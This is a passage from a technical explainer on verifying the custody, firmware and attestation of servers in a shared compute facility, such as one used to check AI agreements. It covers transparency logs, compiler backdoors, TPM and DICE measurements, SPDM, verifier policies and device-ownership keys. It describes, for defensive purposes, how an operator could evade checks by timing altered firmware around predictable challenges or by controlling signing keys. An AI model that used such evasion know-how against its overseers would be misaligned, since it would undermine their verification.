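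A related system, in-toto, can follow the whole process. The project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it, and whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If the hash of the source code approved for version 2.8 differs from the hash of the code the build machine started from, a checker will see that somebody changed the code in between. But if the same person controls the review, the build and all the signing keys, the records can agree and still be false.

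Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the build machine. The Vendor publishes the source code, the exact tools and the instructions, and anyone who follows them should get the same file, bit for bit. This takes some care, because compilers often insert the build time or a local folder name. The laboratory also has to leave the Vendor's signature out of the comparison, because it can't recreate the signature without the Vendor's private key. If the Vendor won't publish its code, the two funders could each send a specialist to build it under a confidentiality agreement and compare the hashes.

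A software component list, or software bill of materials, records the libraries in the firmware and their versions. If researchers find a flaw in a network library, the funders can check within minutes whether firmware version 2.8 contains the flawed library. The list is much less useful against a deliberate back door, because whoever added one is unlikely to list it.

The Vendor, perhaps under pressure from its government, could sign a special version for this one facility even if all these records are in order for the public version 2.8. A public transparency log makes that harder to hide. The log stores a hash for each release in a tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash at the top depends on every entry. With a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that version 2.8 is among them. Other short proofs show that today's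 log still contains everything in yesterday's.

If the verifier rejects any firmware that isn't in the log, the Vendor has to publish the special version's hash there, where everybody can see it. Someone still has to watch the log for unexplained entries and investigate them. The funders should also compare the log's top hash with the one other customers receive, since a dishonest log operator could show different logs to different groups.

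### Why reading the source code is not enough

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described the basic limit of code review in a lecture published in 1984. Someone could change a compiler so that it recognises a login program's source code and adds a secret password to the binary. Anyone who reads the login program's source will find nothing wrong, but the change is still visible in the compiler's source.

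The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker builds this version once, installs it, and restores the clean source code. From then on, every login program and new compiler built with it contains the back door, and nobody can find it by reading the source code of either.

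The same trick would work on firmware. Thousands of people could read the code for version 2.8 and approve it, and the file on server 417 could still contain code that none of them saw. Reproducible builds would not reveal it if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because every build would produce the same compromised file.

The security researcher David A. Wheeler developed a test for whether a compiler has been compromised. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncompromised and its output is repeatable, the final file should match the one that the suspect compiler produces from that source. An attacker could defeat the test only by also compromising the second compiler in a compatible way, which is much harder if the attacker can't predict which compiler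 the tester will choose.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply Thompson's point to firmware that reports on itself and might hide changes to its own code. They propose opening the chip and reading the memory that stores the firmware, ideally checking only the small program that starts first. They still expect ordinary remote checks to catch cruder tampering.

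### Caliptra and the SAFE programme

Few funders have the staff to examine firmware themselves, but they can use reviews done under the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A manufacturer hires an approved security firm to review its firmware, and the firm signs a short report that identifies the exact version by its hash. Every customer can then use the same report.

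In an early example, Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review Caliptra under SAFE's requirements. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. It measures the firmware of the surrounding chip and authorises updates. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days studying the code in read-only memory, the first replaceable program that code starts, and the main firmware.

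The reviewers found one flaw that could have defeated secure boot. Caliptra used a hashing circuit that other parts of the chip could also reach. A malicious chip could interfere with this circuit during the check, making Caliptra verify a clean firmware file and then run a malicious one. Other flaws affected the measurements; for example, a change to one set could affect what Caliptra reported for another. Caliptra's developers fixed every reported problem, and the reviewers confirmed the fixes by 13 October 2023, after finding one more issue during the retest.

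This is good evidence that outside review is worth paying for, since the code was public and its developers included specialists from large companies. But the review had limits. Caliptra is written mostly in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, but hundreds of sections of its code had some of those protections switched off. Kisliakov and colleagues did not have time to examine them all, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach from outside. They also had to use an outdated version of one specification, because only members of the Trusted Computing Group could see the new draft.

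At the time of the review, Caliptra relied on another component on the same chip to supply its firmware. Caliptra could check the firmware's signature but could not measure the component that delivered it, so the chain of trust actually began outside Caliptra. The reviewers recommended finishing a version that loads its own firmware from storage.

In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs a chip's electricity at the right moment to make it skip an instruction. Software defences only lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, and an attacker who has the device can keep trying. A server that spent three weeks in an unknown warehouse is therefore more worrying than one that was missing for an hour.

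For server 417, a report like this is useful only if the assessor can match the hash of the reviewed firmware to the hash of the firmware that the server runs. The read-only code needs particular attention because a manufacturer usually can't change it after making the chip. A processor that left the factory with the flawed code would still have the flaw after Caliptra's developers corrected the public source. Baker and colleagues add that a customer would have to confirm that an open-source root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

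### How many servers to inspect

Opening and testing all 1,000 servers could take months, so the laboratory will probably inspect a random sample. Suppose someone altered 10 of them and the laboratory inspects 100. The first altered server has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being outside the sample. If it is outside, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on up to the tenth:

Chance of missing all ten = 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

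The laboratory therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. To reach 95%, it has to inspect about 260. The result depends heavily on how many servers the attacker altered:

| Altered servers | Chance of finding at least one by inspecting 100 | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | More than 99% | 57 |

Sampling works well against an attacker who needs many machines, for example to steal a noticeable share of the computing time, but badly against one who needs only a single machine. Servers that run the control plane or the scheduler are few and very powerful, so the laboratory should inspect all of them and sample the other machines.

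The sample also has to be random. If the Operator chooses the servers or knows the choice a week in advance, the calculation is invalid. Inspecting whole racks to save time can be almost as damaging. Suppose the servers stand in 100 racks of ten, and the laboratory inspects ten whole racks. If all ten altered servers are in one rack, the laboratory has only a 10% chance of finding any of them, even though it has inspected 100 servers.

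The largest assumption is that an inspector always recognises an altered server. If inspectors recognise each one only half the time, the chance of success with 100 inspections drops from 65% to about 40%. More inspections can make up for that if the mistakes are independent, as they might be when a tired technician misreads a serial number. But if all ten servers contain the same alteration and the inspection method can't detect it, the laboratory will miss all ten even if it inspects every server in the building.

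### Changes inside a chip

A hidden circuit in an accelerator is the clearest example. It might do nothing until it receives a particular sequence of data, and then reveal a secret key. The chip's serial number, certificate and firmware would all be correct, so server 417 would still pass its checks.

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper concerns agreements between rival states, describe how inspectors could look for such a circuit:

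1. They take a random sample of chips, remove the layers of each chip one by one, and scan them with an electron microscope. They compare the scans with the layout that the designer claims to have used.
2. They work out the circuit from the layout and compare it with the designer's claimed circuit. Companies already use similar methods to investigate failures and in legal disputes over designs.
3. If they don't trust the designer, they also examine the claimed circuit itself for back doors.

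The last step is necessary because a dishonest designer could include the hidden circuit in the official design, and the first two comparisons would then match. Instead of the second step, inspectors could rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. But this software doesn't always give the same result twice, and it can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design. Inspectors could also watch the chips being made, or the customer could buy only from a designer and a factory that it trusts.

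Scanning would be slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The researchers suggest examining a different layer on each of many identical chips at the same time, or scanning only the part that handles security. The second option is much cheaper but leaves the rest of the chip unexamined.

It also destroys every chip in the sample. If ten servers contained altered accelerators, 80 of the facility's 8,000 chips would be altered, and inspectors would have to destroy about 290 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100, those 290 chips would cost nearly $9 million. If the hidden circuit is instead part of the design, every chip contains it and a handful of samples would be enough, but the circuit would be difficult to recognise among billions of legitimate components.

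The researchers describe most of these methods as technically ambitious and list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. The methods may also require the Vendor to disclose closely guarded designs, which a customer with 8,000 accelerators probably can't insist on. For now, B's assessor should report that the funders are trusting the Vendor about the chips' internal design. A 95% figure from the server inspections applies only to alterations the inspectors could see.

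### Possession and command

Suppose the file on server 417 is complete. The Vendor's certificate matches the machine, each carrier signed for the crate, the laboratory inspected the server on arrival, and an independent firm reviewed its firmware. The assessor then has good evidence of who held the server on each date and what condition it was in when it entered service.

The custody file does not establish who can command the server today. An administrator in another country can install an older firmware version over the network. The Vendor can sign a new version, or the Operator can give Funder A's staff a password for the management controller. In all three cases, the server stays in the same place and its custody file remains accurate.

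The file can still narrow down who might have made a physical change. If 417 passed its comparison on 3 March and failed on 9 November because of an unfamiliar management controller, the assessor can start with the people who entered the hall between those dates. For a remote change, there are many more suspects, since anyone with the right password or signing key could have made it.

The custody entry showing who had the server when its first owner key was installed does bear directly on command. Whoever installed that key could choose whose signature the server would require for every later firmware update.

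## Collecting and checking attestation evidence

Apart from repairs, the custody file for server 417 ends when the server enters service. To find out what it has started since then, the assessor has to question the machine itself, in six steps:

1. List every root of trust in the server.
2. Send each one a fresh random challenge (the nonce).
3. Collect the signed measurements.
4. Check the signatures and the certificates behind them.
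5. Compare the measurements with the reference values.
6. Record the verdict together with the evidence for it.

Engineers have largely standardised steps 2 to 4. Step 5 depends on whose reference values the funders choose, which no protocol specifies.

### Roots of trust in one server

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) explains that, as of May 2024, many of the company's machines no longer had a single root of trust. One root might measure what started on the main processor, and another what started on a network card.

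Suppose server 417 has eight accelerators, two network cards, a management controller and a TPM. If only the TPM answers the challenge, a "pass" covers one of twelve devices. Network equipment belongs on the list of devices to check because it increasingly has its own attestation. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, from NVIDIA, covers several of the company's recent network cards and the switch chip in its latest NVLink system, which connects accelerators to each other.

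The assessor should build the list of parts from the platform certificate and the purchase contract. If the list comes from the server's own inventory, a part missing from that inventory will never receive a challenge. A part that can't sign anything should stay on the list, marked "no evidence".

### The extend operation

A TPM keeps boot measurements in registers, and software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register:

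new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end. A boot register resets only when the machine restarts.

Suppose 417 starts a bootloader, then a hypervisor, then an operating system, and measures each one before running it. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so the table uses a toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000.

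| Stage | Agreed software: measurement | Register | Altered hypervisor: measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 312 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| Hypervisor | 845 | 029 | 846 | 030 |
| Operating system | 127 | 330 | 127 | 337 |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the earlier ones. Starting the same programs in a different order would normally change the result too.

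In the toy version, the altered hypervisor could hide itself by extending the register once more with 971, which changes 337 back to 330. Nobody can feasibly find such a number for a real hash function. The hypervisor also can't prevent its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded that measurement before the hypervisor ran.

The final value shows that something changed but not what. The machine therefore keeps a log of every measurement, and the verifier repeats the calculation from the log. An intruder can edit the log, but the recalculated value will then differ from the one the TPM signed.

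### How DICE ties a key to firmware

A network card may have no room for a TPM. Many such devices use a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) instead, which makes one of the device's signing keys depend on its firmware. At each start, read-only code combines a secret unique to the chip with a hash of the firmware:

derived secret = F(device secret, H(firmware))

F is a one-way function, so firmware that receives the derived secret can't compute the device secret from it, and the hardware blocks access to the device secret until the next restart. The chip then generates a key pair, the "alias" key, from the derived secret. The same firmware always produces the same alias key on that chip, and changing one byte of the firmware produces a different key.

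A verifier still has to know which firmware an alias key belongs to. In the arrangement Google Cloud describes, the chip's manufacturer certifies a permanent device key, and the device key certifies the alias key. The alias key's certificates contain the chip's serial number and the measurement of its firmware, so a signature made with that key identifies the chip and its firmware.

This helps the funders recover from security flaws. Suppose version 5 of the network card's firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker steal the alias key. Once the Operator installs version 6, the card derives a new key, and the verifiers can reject every certificate that names version 5. The stolen key is then useless, and nobody has to replace 2,000 network cards.

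DICE identifies the firmware that a device started, but that firmware may not be behaving as intended. If an intruder takes over the firmware while it is running, the intruder can sign with its key and the evidence will look normal. Extracting the device secret would be worse, but that usually requires physical access to the chip.

### How SPDM carries the evidence

The verifier is outside the server, while the accelerators and network cards communicate over the server's internal connections. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives these components a common way to present evidence. DMTF, an industry body that develops standards for managing computers, publishes SPDM.

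In a typical exchange, the management controller and a network card first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The controller then fetches the card's certificates and sends a challenge for the card to sign. Finally, it requests the card's measurements, and the card returns them with a signature that also covers a nonce.

The controller can pass the result to an outside verifier through Redfish, DMTF's web interface for managing servers. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* shows an administrator fetching signed measurements with ordinary web requests. The controller records every new measurement request in its event log, which helps an assessor confirm that checks took place when the Operator claims they did.

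Google Cloud sends attestation evidence through the management controller but gives the controller no special trust in this exchange. A compromised controller can't change a measurement without invalidating the network card's signature. It can delay or drop an answer, so the verifier must never count a missing answer as a pass. An intruder in the controller can also do much other harm, and the controller's own firmware needs a separate check, with evidence signed by a root of trust that this firmware can't alter.

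DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.0. ISO and IEC adopted the SPDM collection in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Buyers can now cite an international standard in a contract, but the devices may use older versions. NVIDIA's guide for its network cards and switches lists SPDM 1.1, and its accelerator report is also an SPDM 1.1 message. A purchase contract that requires only "SPDM support" could leave the funders without functions they expected from the newer version.

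### A signed policy for each machine

The verifier needs a record of the answers it should receive. Google Cloud describes a separate policy for each machine, with a set of entries for every root of trust. For the third accelerator in server 417, the entries might be as follows.

| Entry in the policy | Value for accelerator 3 | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | The chip maker's | The signature comes from a device of unknown origin |
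| Unique hardware identity | This accelerator's serial number | Someone fitted a different accelerator, perhaps a genuine one |
| Firmware identity | The approved version of the root of trust's own firmware | The component that does the measuring has itself changed |
| Expected measurements | One or more for each stage of its start-up | Altered or outdated software started |
| Name and physical location | "Accelerator 3", third slot | Used mainly to direct repairs to the right part |

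The policy also has a signature and a revocation number, which prevents anyone from bringing back a policy that Google has withdrawn.

Google's control plane generates the policy from a record of the machine's parts and the software assigned to it. It then signs the policy and stores it on that machine, which can't alter the policy without invalidating the signature. Verifiers keep local copies of the public keys and revocation list they need, so they can run checks even when a central database is unavailable.

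The verifier first confirms that the policy is authentic and still valid. It sends its nonces, then checks that each signature leads back to the right root certificate, that the device and its firmware are the expected ones, that the nonce is correct, and that the measurements match. Google uses the verdict to decide whether a machine may receive jobs.

This design suits a company that chooses its own parts, assigns its own software and runs its own verifiers. In the funders' facility, it would create three ways to change what counts as approved:

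- The holder of the policy-signing key can sign a policy that lists altered firmware.
- Whoever distributes the revocation list can keep an old policy in force by leaving it off the list.
- Whoever builds the verifier's operating system can add another signing key, because Google delivers the accepted public keys as part of that system.

Funder B should find out who can do each of these. A repair also requires a new policy, since a replacement network card has a different serial number. If the funders already approve changes to the parts list jointly, they could approve the new policy at the same time.

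### What an accelerator reports

If the accelerators in 417 are NVIDIA's, each one signs a report of its own measurements, and a verifier evaluates the report and issues a result. The measurements cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the hardware's state during start-up, some of its running state, and the microcode (very low-level instructions) that the driver loads onto the chip. NVIDIA's list also includes "signed opaque data" (proprietary structures). An outside assessor can confirm that these match the reference values without learning what they do.

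NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the format of the result. The result records whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates were valid or revoked, whether the measurements matched, and which driver and firmware versions were in use. It also records the accelerator's identity and whether secure boot and debugging were enabled. B's policy should reject an accelerator with debugging enabled, because debugging tools can expose what a chip is doing.

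NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and firmware release, then signs them and publishes them through its own online service. It also operates the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, a cloud verifier that compares reports with those values and returns a signed result. One company therefore makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware, sets the reference values and can check reports against them.

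NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service named in its title. This suits a customer mainly worried about an intruder in its own data centre, who can't easily reach a verifier that NVIDIA runs elsewhere. But the service doesn't protect the funders from NVIDIA. If the company signed altered firmware and matching reference values, attestation would still pass. NVIDIA also collects users' internet addresses and the unique identities of their accelerators, and a government might not want a foreign company to have that record of its hardware.

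A funder can compare attestation evidence with reference values on its own computers, but this only partly removes its dependence on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that still uses NVIDIA's services for reference values and certificate status. A funder can also host Trustee, open-source software that checks evidence before releasing secrets, but NVIDIA's instructions configure it to send accelerator evidence to NVIDIA's cloud verifier.

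B can at least watch for unexplained changes. According to an IETF wiki page, the reference-value service is public and can list its entries for accelerators, network cards and switches. B's laboratory could save a copy of every entry and investigate any change to the values for an existing version.

NVIDIA released version 1.0 of a new attestation toolkit in January 2026 and version 1.2 in March. Intel's June guidance (Intel, 2026) describes a combined check of a confidential virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA accelerators, which is enough to cover all of server 417. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the accelerators' evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed result covering both. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. Intel can use a local verifier in place of NVIDIA's service, but the local verifier also needs NVIDIA's reference values and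 certificate status.

In Intel's sample result for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the accelerators' own certificates expire in the year 9999, but the certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027. A funder that wants to check the same machines in 2030 will probably need NVIDIA to keep issuing signed reference values for them.

### A test of combined processor and accelerator evidence

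Evidence from a processor and evidence from an accelerator can each be genuine and still come from different servers. The Greek security company CENSUS tested how to link them on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 accelerators. The processors used Intel's TDX technology to run a confidential virtual machine. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that Intel's combined check did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so the team linked the two halves itself:

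1. The customer's computer sent a nonce to the virtual machine, which created a new key pair and a certificate.
2. The virtual machine returned TDX evidence that contained the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The customer's computer checked Intel's signatures and compared the measurements with known good values.
4. It opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the machine at the other end used the same certificate.
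5. Over that connection, the virtual machine sent the result of the accelerator check. The customer's computer validated it with NVIDIA's service before uploading any work.

The hash of the certificate connects the processor evidence to the accelerator evidence. Without it, a dishonest operator could take the first from a clean server and the second from somewhere else. In this design the virtual machine generated the nonce for the accelerator, so the customer had to rely on the software measured in step 3 to use a fresh one.

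CENSUS found that the basic checks worked but had limits. It rebuilt the Intel component that signs the evidence from source and obtained the expected measurement. It could not do the same for the TDX module that isolates the virtual machine, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of its virtual firmware but did not publish the source code. The customer could confirm that the TDX module and the firmware had the expected hashes but had to trust Intel and Google about what the code did.

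Intel's control of the signing keys is a more basic problem. CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, which would let it sign altered evidence that passes every certificate check. CENSUS considered this unlikely and did not report that it had happened. The possibility still belongs in the assessor's notes on the Vendor's powers, because Funder B can't rule it out by checking signatures more carefully.

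The accelerator's report also has a gap, because it covers firmware that the driver loads onto the accelerator but doesn't establish that the driver itself is genuine. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection to the accelerator, so the processor's evidence has to cover the driver, for instance with a measurement taken before the driver loads. An assessor who sees "driver measurements: match" in an accelerator result could easily think that the driver had already been checked.

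CENSUS also found an apparently unintentional bug in Intel's verification service, and advises customers to compare the service's result with the original evidence. The team couldn't divide an H100 among several users in confidential mode and did not find out why. If this still doesn't work on the funders' machines, A and B would have to use separate accelerators for confidential work. A newer driver than the one in NVIDIA's deployment guide crashed the virtual machine, which suggests that funders who insist on attestation may sometimes have to wait for updates.

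This was one test of a preview service in April 2025, and Intel's 2026 guidance indicates that at least the combined check has since become more widely available. A routine update is less likely to supply the missing source code or remove Intel's signing power.

### Who decides what counts as approved

A verifier can confirm that evidence is genuine without checking whether the software is acceptable. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, an engineer who works on confidential computing at Google, explains that Intel's verification service, at the time of writing, confirmed that TDX evidence was genuine and that the host had a known security version. It did not check the measurements of the customer's virtual machine. Microsoft's service returned those measurements for the customer to compare. Genuine evidence about an altered hypervisor could therefore pass if nobody compared the measurements.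 When the Operator reports that 417 "passed attestation", B should ask which list of measurements the verifier used.

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), an IETF working-group draft, addresses machines whose parts need different verifiers. In its scheme, each verifier's owner controls the policy for judging the evidence.

Suppose the Operator installs altered management controller firmware on 417. The altered version's hash begins with 9c instead of the agreed version's 3f. The outcome depends on who runs the verifier.

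| | One verifier, run by the Operator | Separate verifiers, run by A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | The Operator can add 9c to the list | Each funder keeps its own list, which contains only 3f |
| Verdict on 417 | Pass | Two failures |
| If A secretly agrees to the change | B still receives a pass | A's verifier passes 417 and B's fails it |
| A genuine urgent update | The Operator adds the new hash and installs the update | Both funders must add the new hash first, or their checks will fail |
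| Dependence on the chip maker | Remains | Remains |

Separate verifiers give B much better evidence but make updates slower. The arrangement works only if each funder sends its own nonces and receives the original evidence with the devices' signatures. If the Operator collects the evidence and forwards only a summary, B's verifier can check little except the summary.

The same problem arises when one verifier coordinates the others. Deshpande and colleagues describe a "lead verifier" that divides a machine's evidence among specialised verifiers and combines their results. They warn that the lead verifier is a single point of failure because, if compromised, it could approve a malicious machine. The Operator might volunteer for this role because it already manages the servers. The funders should refuse, or at least insist on receiving every specialised verifier's signed result alongside the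 combined one.

Server 417 keeps running after it fails B's check, so the failure alone gives B no control over it. B can block the server only if something depends on the result of B's check, such as the release of a decryption key or the server's right to receive jobs. If the facility admits a server only when both verifiers pass it, neither A nor the Operator can put 9c into service without B. But either funder could then stop the whole facility by refusing to approve a necessary update. If one verifier's pass is enough, the Operator needs to persuade only one funder.

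The chip maker can influence the verdict in both columns. If it revokes the certificate behind its reference values, a verifier that respects the revocation will start rejecting accelerators it previously accepted. B could ignore the revocation, but it would have to judge for itself whether the old values were still safe.

B also has to choose between approving exact versions and approving signers. deeglaze expects most policies to accept any measurement signed by a trusted software provider. This needs little maintenance, but it lets the Vendor decide which versions are acceptable, including a special version made for one facility. A list of exact hashes keeps that decision with the funders but gives them work at every update. A reasonable compromise would be to approve exact versions for the management controllers and the scheduler's servers, and to accept the Vendor's signature for less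 powerful components.

The policy should also cover the hardware. The Trusted Computing Group divides a cloud verifier's policy into a software part and a hardware part. The hardware part covers, among other things, whether a device came from an approved manufacturer and is in the expected data centre. Ordinary cloud customers can see little of the evidence for this part, but B can get much of it from the custody file.

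Running several verifiers takes more work if every manufacturer describes its reference values differently. The IETF is developing a common format called CoRIM, which NVIDIA already uses for its network devices. In March 2026, the IETF still listed it as a draft, at version 10.

Using separate verifiers can also expose confidential information. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) examines cases in which a malicious verifier uses attestation to extract sensitive information. For example, the measurements might reveal to B's verifier which version of a confidential program A was running. The funders can limit this by sending evidence about the server to both verifiers and evidence about a job only to the funder that owns that job.

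### What can change between checks

Suppose B's verifier checks server 417 every day at 09:00, and the Operator knows this. Each day, the Operator could restart the server with an altered hypervisor at 09:05 and restore the agreed version at 08:30 the next morning. B's records would show a pass every day, although the server ran the altered version for more than 23 hours out of 24.

Random timing makes this harder. If challenges arrive independently at an average rate of r per hour, and the altered software runs for t hours, then:

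chance of at least one challenge in that time = 1 − e^(−rt)

If a facility runs altered software for six hours and challenges are sent at random times, averaging one a day, there is a 22% chance that at least one falls within those hours. An average of one an hour raises that chance to more than 99%. A challenge during those hours exposes the change only if the measurements cover the altered software.

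A TPM's signed answer also includes a count of the machine's restarts. In the example, each daily answer would contain a correct measurement but also show two unreported restarts. B should compare this count with the Operator's maintenance records.

Neither method detects changes to a running system, so continuous assurance has to add evidence as events happen. One option is to measure programs and drivers as the operating system loads them and extend a register with each measurement. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture does this, and CENSUS mentions it as a way to check the accelerator driver. It would not detect malicious code that an intruder inserted directly into a running program's memory.

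Another way is to have the server deliberately invalidate its measurements after certain events. deeglaze suggests that after an emergency login or a suspected intrusion, the server should stop its job, delete its credentials and then extend a boot register. If an engineer logs in to 417 at 02:10, every later check fails until somebody restarts the server, so B learns that something happened. This works only if the engineer can't disable the function before logging in.

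Devices can also raise alerts themselves. Version 1.4 of DMTF's specification lets another component subscribe to a device's security events. NVIDIA's list of commands for its network devices does not include event subscriptions, so a verifier has to keep requesting new measurements from them.

B can limit the value of an old verdict by making access temporary. In one design that CENSUS describes, an outside service releases a disk's decryption key only after a successful check, and can refuse the next request. In the alternative, the virtual machine creates the key itself and ties it to its own measurements. The server needs no outside connection, but nobody outside can withhold the key. The outside service suits B better, although it can't take back a key or data already in the server's memory.

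For every check, B should keep the nonce, the original evidence, the result, and the reference values and policy in force at the time. A later assessor can then repeat the comparison and look for an innocent explanation. For example, NVIDIA acknowledged that memory repair could cause failures with older drivers. If the management controller's measurement changed from 3f to 9c between two checks on 14 May, the record narrows down when the new firmware started. To find out who could have approved the firmware, the assessor has to identify the keys the controller accepts and the people who can use or replace them.

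## Finding out who can change the firmware

Suppose an engineer at the Operator loaded the altered firmware that server 417's management controller started on 14 May. The controller should have run that firmware only if it carried a signature the controller accepts.

A device's firmware owner is the party whose keys determine which firmware the device accepts. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne of IBM (2018) point out in *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* that the owner need not have bought the device, possess it, or hold any rights to the firmware's code. A party becomes the owner by installing a public key with the first version of the firmware, and the device uses that key to check later versions.

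More often, the owner's key signs other keys, and the holders of those keys sign the firmware. This lets the owner delegate the work, but a contractor unknown to the funders may then be able to approve firmware. The assessor should therefore ask for every key in the hierarchy. According to Palmer and colleagues, the firmware owner of a server with secure boot is typically its manufacturer, and the server's factory settings determine whether anyone else can take over ownership. Until someone shows otherwise, the assessor should assume that the Vendor owns the firmware of every device in 417.

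### A handover between two rival states

A device that changes hands has to store more than one key. Palmer and colleagues propose a record with four entries: the current owner, the previous owner, a designated successor, and whether the previous owner can take the device back. If the record names a successor, the device rejects a transfer to anyone else. The current owner starts a transfer by signing a command that names the new owner. The record takes up less than 6 kilobytes, so even a cheap chip can store it.

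Their worked example is a transfer from the fictional Republic of Utopia to the People's Republic of Utopia, which are suspicious of each other. The transfer can take several routes, including these:

| Stage | Current owner | Previous owner | Successor | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct handover that Utopia can still cancel | People's Republic | Utopia | Not needed | Yes |
| Direct handover that Utopia can't cancel | People's Republic | Utopia | Not needed | No |
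| Handover through a "service key" that both states know | Service key | Utopia | People's Republic | No |

While Utopia can still cancel, each state can effectively control the device without the other's consent. The People's Republic can give commands as the current owner, and Utopia can take the device back. In the table of six powers, each state would have the entry "alone", which is the opposite of joint control. The service key has a similar weakness because each state has a copy. If the record doesn't name a successor, even Utopia can claim the device again, despite the "No" in the last column.

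Funders A and B would make the same mistake if they created one private key and each kept a copy. Either could then approve firmware alone, and the signature wouldn't show which funder had signed. Palmer and colleagues suggest a better extension, in which the record also includes the number of signatures a critical command needs.

### Two keys and four states

The Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification, by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, divides the owner's power between two keys. The code authentication key checks the owner's signature on firmware. The locking authorization key checks requests to replace or remove the code authentication key. The device stores both public keys, and a party "holds" one of them if it has the matching private key. A device is always in one of four states:

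- **Uninitialised.** The device has no owner keys, and only the manufacturer's keys check its firmware.
- **Volatile.** The device has a code authentication key but loses it when the power goes off.
- **Locked.** The device keeps both owner keys when the power goes off.
- **Disabled.** The device has a locking authorization key but no code authentication key. The manufacturer's keys check the firmware, and nobody else can install an owner key without the locking key's holder.

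These commands move a device between states or change its keys:

| Command | Effect | Signature the device requires |
|---|---|---|
| DOT_INSTALL | Installs a code authentication key until the power goes off | None |
| DOT_LOCK | Adds a locking authorization key and makes both keys permanent | From the holder of the new locking key |
| DOT_ROTATE | Replaces the code authentication key while the device stays locked | From the locking key's holder |
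| DOT_UNLOCK | Removes the locking key and makes the code authentication key temporary again | From the locking key's holder |
| DOT_DISABLE | Puts an uninitialised device in the disabled state | From the holder of the new locking key |
| DOT_OVERRIDE | Erases the owner's keys | From the manufacturer |

DOT_ROTATE doesn't need approval from the holder of the old code authentication key, so the locking key is the more powerful of the two, although it never signs firmware.

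Before a device unlocks, it issues a challenge for the locking key's holder to sign. When locking the device, the owner chooses whether the challenge will be a new random number, the device's fixed identifier, or a fixed value. If the funders used the same fixed value and locking key everywhere, one signature could unlock all 8,000 accelerators, and anyone who copied that signature could reuse it years later. They should choose the random number, even though each device then needs its own signature.

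The funders should also ask whether a device would accept an old DOT_ROTATE request again. In the specification's outline, the signature on that request covers only the new key. If the funders replaced a key because somebody had stolen it, an old request, saved and sent again, could bring the stolen key back. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains Caliptra, describes a version of the command in its *MCU Firmware Format*. That version includes a limit on the number of one-time fuses the chip has burned, and a chip that has reached the limit ignores the request.

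### The vendor override and tenants

Hillier and Zhang include DOT_OVERRIDE because owners lose keys and make mistakes. Without it, a manufacturer might receive a faulty accelerator for repair and be unable to start its own firmware on it. To use the override, the manufacturer signs a random challenge with its private key, and the device returns to the uninitialised state without needing the current owner's consent. A manufacturer may let the owner disable the override when installing the locking key, but doesn't have to.

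The specification also considers tenants, who use a device that somebody else owns. In one arrangement, the tenant holds the code authentication key and the owner keeps the locking key, so the owner can reclaim the machine. Hillier and Zhang treat these ideas as still under discussion, and say the device owner keeps control of the firmware in these arrangements. Funders A and B paid for the accelerators, but if the Operator holds the locking key, the funders are in the position of tenants.

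Funders can discover such an arrangement only if the devices report it. The specification recommends that devices attest four kinds of ownership data:

- measurements of both owner keys
- the current ownership state
- the code authentication key that checked the firmware now running
- measurements of the firmware, including the owner's signatures

B should insist on receiving these in signed evidence. A simpler status command returns the ownership state and a hash of each key, but the outline doesn't include a signature in the reply, so whoever controls the management controller could probably forge it. The recommended data also don't explicitly include whether the vendor override is active, so the assessor has to ask the Vendor and, if possible, test the answer.

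### How other designs divide the power

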